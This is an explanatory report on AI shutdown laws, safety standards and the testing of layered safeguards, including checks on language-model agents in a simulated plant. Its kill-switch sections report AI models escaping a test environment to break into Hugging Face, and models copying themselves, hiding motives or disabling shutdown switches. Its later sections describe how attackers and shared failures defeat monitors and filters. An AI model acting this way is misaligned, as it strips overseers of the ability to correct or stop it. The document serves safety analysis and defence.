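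The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard covers. If the chlorine model's supplier followed a cybersecurity standard, it would not be presumed to meet the requirements for training data. A provider may also demonstrate compliance without following the standard, but this is usually more work. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by following standards. The amended Act allows this only if the manufacturer has also followed harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, for all the AI requirements.

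In June 2026 none of the three standards below was harmonised.

| Standard | Subject | Stage in June 2026 | Planned publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Final vote closed | 4 August 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry | 12 January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry | 30 May 2027 |

CEN's *Artificial intelligence* entry for EN 18286 describes a standard that covers the provider's whole organisation, from system design to reporting serious incidents. The standard includes data management, but a separate draft, prEN 18284, covers dataset quality in detail.

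The cybersecurity draft addresses the problems in the previous two sections more directly. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* entry for prEN 18282 lists measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, along with tests of how well a system resists it. According to the draft, nobody can eliminate all the risks. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another one and justify the choice in its documentation. This flexibility is sensible because no known filter reliably stops poisoning, but it also means compliance will not show that a model is free of backdoors. Some providers may not need this standard, because a system that meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on connected products, counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

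Under the logging draft, a regulator should be able to tell from the logs whether a system was working within its intended purpose. According to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry for prEN 18229-1, an event worth logging can be an expected change that did not happen, such as a sensor reading that stays the same when it should vary. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace its cause. A water plant that deleted the relevant records after 90 days might not meet this requirement. The draft covers only logging, so it doesn't explain how to build the stop control in Article 14.

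The draft logging standard reached the enquiry stage more than 15 months after the due date listed in CEN's entry. If CEN publishes the standard on 30 May 2027, providers of Annex III systems will have only about six months to apply it, and less if the Commission takes time to cite it.

### Two voluntary frameworks

Organisations outside the EU, or with systems that are not high-risk, often use voluntary frameworks. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework addresses automatic fail-safes more directly than the AI Act does. Under the framework, organisations should demonstrate that a system can fail safely, particularly when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge. They should also have mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance is inconsistent with its intended use, and assign responsibility for using them. The framework does not prescribe a response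 time or a test for these mechanisms. It also recommends that organisations document how they collected and selected their data, and whether the data are representative and suitable.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, covers data more fully. It includes controls for acquiring and preparing data, checking their quality and recording their provenance. Other controls cover monitoring and event logs, but none is specifically about switching a system off. An organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the omission, and outside auditors can certify that it meets the standard. A certificate shows that the organisation has a management process, but it does not show that a particular model is safe or give a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. EN 18286 does, however, include a table that matches its own clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001.

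### The American shutdown bills

California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, but the governor vetoed it. In July 2026, U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would let the federal government order a shutdown. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

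The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers any company that offers others an AI system developed with computing power worth more than $100 million and that earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. The company would have to be able to stop the model from answering requests, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down completely.

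The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
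- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions without permission.

The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The secretary would first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would carry out the order itself because, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill gives the government no access to the company's servers. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. The request would not suspend the order and would fail if the secretary did not reply within five days.

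The fourth kind of incident has no minimum level of harm, so an agent that weakened its own monitoring could trigger an order even if nothing else went wrong. But the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and the Hugging Face attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) therefore raises the question of whether the bill would cover the incident that prompted it. One could argue that the test ended when the models left the controlled environment, but the bill's text does not make this clear.

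Another gap is that the revenue rule, read literally, would exempt a new model in its first calendar year, because the model earned nothing the year before. The Department of Homeland Security could close this gap when it updates the definitions, which the bill requires it to do every year.

On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. Otherwise its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

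Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a shutdown mechanism in advanced models sold in the United States, but the companies, not the government, would decide when to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy tried to pass the bill through a fast-track procedure that needed every senator's consent, and Senator Rand Paul objected. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy rejected the proposal because of the delay it would cause. A House bill with the same name followed on 24 September. The UK government has rejected a proposed kill-switch law.

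### Would a legal shutdown power help?

A company may hesitate to shut down a model that earns it millions of dollars a day, even when the model endangers people who are not its customers. This is the main reason to let someone outside the company order the shutdown. The US government can already force a withdrawal without a dedicated law, as it did in June when it used export controls on Anthropic's two models. The Kill Switch Act would improve on this by adding a list of triggers, a report to Congress and a route to court, but it would not stop the government from using export controls again.

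Critics doubt that such an order would work. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that models can resist by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, and reports that developers have caught them trying all three. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point objects that AI now runs on phones, laptops and networks everywhere, so someone would have to find every copy. This objection is strong for models that people have downloaded, but weaker for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, where the developer can cut the power or network connection without the model's cooperation.

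Speed is a more general problem. Knight Capital lost most of its money in 45 minutes, and a cabinet member who has to consult two other officials could not have acted in time. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, says the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. A federal order could still help with a danger that lasts for days, such as a flaw that a company refuses to fix, but in a fast incident the company's own ability to stop the model matters much more.

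Officials could also abuse this power. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out that the administration in office would decide when to use it. An official who disliked a company could cite a minor case of unintended behaviour and take its model offline while the company appealed. The proportionality requirement offers some protection, but a court might need weeks to enforce it. Setting a minimum level of harm for the fourth kind of incident would reduce this risk, but it would also make the government wait longer to act against a model that is behaving dangerously and has not yet hurt anyone.

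The third objection is disruption. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio tells ITPro that workflows could fail overnight if a model disappeared. The bill would partly address this by requiring the department to consider the danger to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules. The department would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version, but it would not have to adopt them. Customers would still need their own fallback, and many would be unprepared. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. The bill would not change this, because it regulates the developers of the largest models, not the companies that use agents.

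The penalty might also be too small for the largest developers. A company that defied an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day. This is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year, but only about 15% of the daily revenue of one that earns $50 billion.

The requirement to maintain a shutdown capability is easier to justify than the power to order its use, because it helps in fast-moving incidents and gives officials less opportunity for abuse. But the bill does not explicitly require regular tests of that capability. It provides for an audit after an emergency order, so a fault might not be discovered until the shutdown is needed.

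### What trading firms already have to do

Financial regulators require automatic limits on trading. Since 2011, the US market access rule has required brokers to block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, and to reject orders that appear to be duplicates or have an unreasonable price or size. The broker must control these checks itself and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them annually.

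Since 2018, EU rules have also required trading firms to have a *kill functionality* that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange they use. Firms must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Staff at Knight lacked this information when the unwanted shares began to accumulate.

| Question | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | US AI Kill Switch Act, as proposed | EU rules for algorithmic trading |
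|---|---|---|---|
| What does the stop affect? | The AI system, which must halt in a safe state | The model or access to it | All orders not yet carried out |
| Which automatic limits are compulsory? | None by name | None by name | Limits on price, order value, volume and number of messages |
| What happens after repeated actions? | Left to the provider | Left to the company | The trading system switches off after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person restarts it |
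| How fast must an alert be? | No general time limit | No time limit for alerts; incident reports within 15 days | Within five seconds |

Even the trading rules let the firm set most of the numbers, which knows its own business better than a regulator does. Specific rules also don't ensure that firms comply. The US rule was already in force when Knight's program failed, but it gave the regulator a clear basis for a penalty, because the regulator could compare Knight's controls with a list of requirements.

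Lawmakers could adapt much of this list for agents that make payments, since a payment also has an amount, a recipient and a point after which the company cannot cancel it. A model that reads scans is harder to regulate this way because a fixed limit would not block its wrong answers, which have no unusual size or price. The regulator has to rely on broader requirements for data, testing and human oversight.

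## How can the combined protection be measured and tested?

Laws that require testing rarely specify how to test several protections together. The simplest method is to measure how often each one fails and multiply the rates, but this is accurate only if the protections fail independently, which they often don't in AI systems.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose an AI system has three layers of protection, such as an input check, a monitor and a fallback, and each fails one time in ten when needed. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is

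0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one in 1,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables all three at once. Each layer still fails 10% of the time, but 1% now comes from the shared cause and 9% from separate causes. The chance that all three fail is about

0.01 + 0.09³ = 0.0107

which is nearly eleven times higher. Engineers in the nuclear, rail and process industries call the shared fraction, here a tenth, the *beta factor*.

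| Arrangement, with each layer failing 10% of the time | Chance that all layers fail |
|---|---|
| Three layers, no shared cause | 0.10% |
| Three layers, a tenth of failures shared | 1.07% |
| Five layers, a tenth of failures shared | 1.00% |
| Three layers, a hundredth of failures shared | 0.20% |

Adding two layers barely reduces the risk, because the shared cause disables them too, whereas removing most of the shared cause cuts the risk by four fifths. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), which examines shared failures among AI safety techniques, gives a more extreme example. Ten independent techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in ten billion times. If they shared a tenth of their failures, they would all fail together about once in 100 times.

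### What AI layers share

Some shared causes are easy to overlook because they do not appear on a diagram of the layers.

| Shared by several layers | How it can disable them together | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model and its monitor learn the same wrong label | Test cases with independent labels |
| Base model, which developers adapt for several jobs | An agent and its reviewer believe the same misleading text | A fixed rule as one of the layers |
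| Sensor | The model and the fallback act on the same false reading | A separate instrument for the fallback |
| Cloud provider | One outage stops the monitor and the emergency stop | A stop control hosted elsewhere |
| Administrator account | A thief turns off the monitor and deletes the backups | A different account for each layer |

Identical software in several safety channels can contain the same defect, a problem nuclear regulators have worked on for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) explains how its reviewers should judge whether a plant's digital controls are diverse enough to cope with such a defect. The commission's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (June 2026) still describes common-cause failures and reliable failure estimates as challenges. An AI company with two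 years of logs is unlikely to have a better estimate of its beta factor, the share of failures that have a common cause.

### Measuring the overlap

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth." *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) offers one way to measure a layer's worth. The test used 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of which a safety check should block. The checks were a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the action's text, and four language models acting as judges.

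| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*

where *P* is the share of dangerous actions that every check missed and *g* is the geometric mean of the checks' own miss rates. For the two judges, *n* is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3. The second judge is therefore worth about a third of an independent layer, while the rules and a judge together are worth about two full layers.

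A check's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to how much it adds to other checks. When Yang added rules about cloud services, the rule set's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1% (counting referrals to a person as misses), but the new rules caught nothing that a panel of three judges had let through. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 85.7% of the dangerous actions on its own but caught a few that the judges missed.

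Models from different suppliers can still make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models agreed more often on wrong answers if they had the same developer or architecture, but also if both were more accurate. Better models may therefore be less independent as judges. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that four models from two companies all answered six of 46 difficult science questions wrongly, often with high confidence. Software written by AI has the same problem. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus collected 48 programs that coding agents had written to one specification, using 23 models, and found that many failures coincided. Knight and Leveson had found the same with human programmers in the 1980s.

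Failures overlap partly because some cases are hard for every check. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) studied defences against prompts that try to make a model break its rules, and found that the difficulty of each case accounted for 71% of the association between failures. Yang's estimates for judges range from 32% to 62%, depending on how one measures difficulty. Changing suppliers would not remove this part of the overlap, though a check that works differently might.

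The good result for the rules also has limits, partly because their developers had added rules after seeing some of the test cases. The rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in the part of the test that covered areas they did not target, such as cloud systems and databases. On a separate third-party collection, every check missed most of the dangerous actions, and the rules' failures overlapped more with the judges'. An operator therefore has to measure the overlap on actions like those its own system takes.

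### Ways to test the whole system

Each kind of test can miss a different sort of problem.

| Test | What the testers do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fault injection | Cause a failure on purpose, for example by freezing a sensor reading | Faults that nobody thought to inject |
| Simulation | Create rare conditions, such as a storm during a power cut | Errors in the simulator |
| Red teaming | Have skilled people try to defeat the protections | Attacks that need more time or knowledge than they had |
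| Shutdown and restoration drill | Trigger the real stop, then restore the system from its backups | Problems that arise only without warning or preparation |
| Incident replay | Feed the data from a past incident to the current system | How events would have changed once the system acted differently |

The last layer of protection is usually used the least. If three independent layers each fail one time in ten, only one dangerous event in 100 reaches the third. Testing the third layer 29 times in real use would take about 2,900 dangerous events, but only 29 simulated events if testers switch off the first two layers. Testers should also disable anything the layers share. For example, turning off the login server shows whether staff can still stop an agent without it.

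A restoration drill should end with a working system, because a backup can load without errors and still be missing data, such as the previous day's orders. Staff should compare the restored data with the original and time the whole process, including how long it takes to reach the person who has the password.

### What to record

Suppose a company injects 200 faults into a test copy of its invoice agent and observes 1,000 hours of normal operation. The table gives invented results.

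| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the fault to the alarm | Median 20 seconds; slowest 6 minutes |
| Time to reach the safe state | From the alarm until no more payments can leave | Median 15 seconds; slowest 4 minutes |
| Missed activations | Faults that should have triggered a stop but did not | 6 of 200 (3%) |
| Needless activations | Stops during normal operation | 9 in 1,000 hours |
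| Harm during the transition | Money misdirected between the fault and the safe state | Median $0; highest $15,000 |
| Actions reversed | Wrong payments fully recovered | 45 of 60 (75%) |

The slowest times matter more than the medians, because detection helps only if the system reaches a safe state before the harm occurs. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider, sets this condition for faults in the protection system itself. If the invoice agent can empty an account in five minutes, a six-minute detection time is too slow.

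The transition to a safe state can also be dangerous. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that a car's fail-safe manoeuvre might cause a collision if other road users behave unexpectedly. A test that measures only whether the car stopped would record such a collision as a success.

The company has to define a miss before the test starts. In Yang's study, some checks referred dangerous actions to a person instead of blocking them. Counting these referrals as misses reversed five conclusions. Referrals should count as catches only if a person is available and usually makes the right decision. Similarly, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends measurable requirements for detecting unfamiliar inputs, to give developers a definite target.

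### ADMITBench and a simulated chemical plant

ADMITBench, released in 2026, tests the advice that language models give to industrial plants. It evaluates the proposed action separately from the diagnosis, because a model can identify a fault correctly and still recommend something harmful. Fixed checks test whether the proposed action has a complete record, is supported by trusted plant data, and addresses the right hazard. They also test whether the model has the authority to take the action and has followed the procedure. A further check can simulate the consequences. An action that fails any of these checks gets no overall score, however good the explanation. The first release covers two simulated plants, and all its cases are public, so developers could tune a model to pass them.

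In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) used the same checks to control a language-model agent in a simulated plant that makes acetone. They introduced 20 combinations of faults, including failed pumps, a leak and a false pressure reading. The agent could start a spare pump or change a target temperature, but it could not override the plant's 11 independent safety functions. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 cases. The table shows how often it stopped with an agent.

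| Model | No check | Review by a language model | Simulation | ADMIT checks | ADMIT checks and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

The checks helped the weakest model most, cutting its stops from 13 to seven. This may be partly because the required form and the feedback on rejected proposals guided the model towards a usable action. The checks did not change the number of stops for Mistral. All four models are small, so the results do not indicate how the best models of 2026 would do.

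Some unchecked actions made matters worse. When a drum began to leak, one agent lowered the drum's target level, which drained it faster. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with about 36 minutes without an agent. In a separate test, the checks blocked 12 of 20 proposals that the researchers had designed to be inadmissible, so an action can pass the checks and still be unacceptable.

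Most of the stops probably meant lost production rather than accidents, because the independent safety functions were still working. The simulation check also had an unrealistic advantage, since it used an exact copy of the simulated plant.

The researchers paused the plant while the agent made each decision, so the results also ignore decision time. One pump failure stops the plant after 6.9 minutes, and in a separate test the monitor took about two minutes to confirm that fault. Mistral with the simulation check averaged 6.75 minutes per decision on the researchers' hardware, so its answer would usually arrive too late. GPT-5 nano with the ADMIT checks took 28 seconds. An earlier design by Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, hands control to a safety fallback if the agent has no acceptable plan within a set time.

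### How many trials are enough?

Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination once, so a difference of one or two stops could be chance. Claims about rare failures need far more trials. If a protection fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the failure rate *p* is 0.001, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* = 3,000 trials is about 5%. A company that sees no failures in 3,000 trials can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. For other rates, the number of failure-free trials needed is roughly three divided by the rate.

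| Claimed failure rate, with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,740 |

Even if ten out of ten drills succeed, the failure rate could be as high as 26%. Running 3,000 drills at one a week would take 58 years, so nearly all the trials have to be automated.

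Good systems can fail such a test. A protection that fails once in 2,000 uses is well within the limit, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. The company should decide in advance what it will do after one failure, because repeating the test until it passes would make the 95% figure meaningless.

Testing the layers separately takes fewer trials but doesn't test the most important assumption, that they fail independently. If each of the three layers succeeds in 29 trials, 87 trials in all, the company can claim that each fails less than one time in ten. It cannot multiply these limits to claim that all three fail together less than one time in 1,000, because no trial involved more than one layer. If the layers share a tenth of their failures, as in the first example, 299 trials of all three together have a 96% chance of revealing at least one joint failure.

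The trials also have to use the system that will be in service. In Yang's study, one supplier answered 50 of 112 batches with a different model version from the one requested. A company that tests a hosted model should record the version for every trial and repeat the relevant tests when the version changes. The trials also have to cover the conditions the system will face, since three thousand trials on sunny days provide almost no evidence about performance in storms.

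### IEEE 7009 and the idea of a grade

A common scale would let buyers compare fail-safe systems without reading every test report. IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017), which authorised the IEEE 7009 project, called for ways to measure, test and certify a system's ability to fail safely "on a scale from weak to strong", and for instructions on improving systems that did badly. IEEE published the standard, IEEE 7009-2024, in July 2024. Its official summary describes methods and tools for building and using fail-safe mechanisms, but does not mention the scale or certification.

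In November 2024, IEEE approved work on an extension, P7009.1, titled *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*. It will cover how to intervene when a system behaves abnormally in use. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still listed it as forthcoming in June 2026.

The working group has published a list of the literature it drew on, the *7009X Evidence Base* (2024). The list has 505 sources, including some for the extension, and classes 365 as systematic syntheses and only 70 as empirical studies. Ken Wallace, who chairs the group, warns in an introduction to the IEEE 7009 evidence base that a listed source did not necessarily influence the standard. The length of the list therefore doesn't show how well tested the standard's methods are.

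MLCommons (2026), a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, proposes a different scale for agents. An agent would first have to show that it can do its task, then that it stays within the tasks it supports. Later levels cover confidentiality, control by the user, unusual circumstances and resistance to attack. This scale is easier to interpret than "weak" or "strong" because a buyer can see which properties nobody has tested yet.

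### Testing a claim in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It breaks a general claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to test. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, takes this approach, and according to *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the argument should cover the performance of the fallback. The argument also has to justify any claim that a safety mechanism is independent. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) notes that the rules for safety-critical car electronics require independent safety mechanisms that detect enough of the possible failures.

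Suppose the company with the invoice agent makes this claim:

- **Claim:** After an accountant triggers the stop, no payment leaves the queue more than ten seconds later, in at least 999 of 1,000 cases.
- **Evidence:** The stop worked in all 3,000 automatic trials on a copy of the payment system.
- **Argument:** The copy runs the same software as the live system, and the trials covered every queue length the company expects.

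The statistics are correct, so a reviewer should look for a condition that was the same in every trial. Here, the login server was working in every trial. The accountant has to log in to use the stop, but the program that sends the payments is already logged in. When the reviewer switches off the server, the stop fails every time and the payments continue.

The company's records show that the server is unavailable 0.2% of the time, or about 18 hours a year. If a stop is equally likely to be needed at any time, it will fail in at least two cases out of 1,000, twice the claimed limit. The real rate could be higher, because the same network fault might both disable the server and confuse the agent.

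The company could limit the claim to times when the server is working, but it would then need another protection for the remaining 18 hours a year. It could instead make the sending program halt unless it receives a fresh permission every few seconds. That would stop the payments during a login failure, but it would also stop them needlessly for about 18 hours a year. Either way, the safety case should record the failed claim and the change that followed, so that nobody later removes the permission check to avoid the delays.

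### When an attacker is looking for the gap

The calculations so far assume that failures have a fixed probability, as they might for worn valves. But an attacker chooses the inputs, learns from each attempt and can repeat whatever works. If a filter lets through one attack in 1,000, an attacker who can make 3,000 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of at least one success, and the successful attack may then work every time.

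Multiplying the layers' failure rates is also unsafe because an attacker can look for an input that defeats all the layers. Yang did not test adaptive attackers and warns that someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Even the pair that behaved like independent layers could therefore routinely fail together.

A red-team report is more useful if it describes the testers' effort than if it gives a percentage. A buyer who reads that "two experts with the source code found no way past the payment limit in ten days" can see which attackers the test represents. The experts might still have succeeded with more time, and a new model might search much faster than they did.

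Detecting failed attempts can matter more than improving the filter. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and each failed attempt has a 1% chance of getting the attacker locked out. The attacker then has about a 9% chance of succeeding before being locked out. If the company detects and locks out 10% of failed attempts instead, the attacker's chance falls to about 1%. The calculation assumes that a locked-out attacker cannot return with a new account, so the red team should also try to do that.

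Limits that do not depend on recognising an attack are easier to test. A cap of $5,000 on each payment applies whatever is written on an invoice, so testers can focus on whether an attacker could change the cap, split a large payment into small ones or pay by another route.
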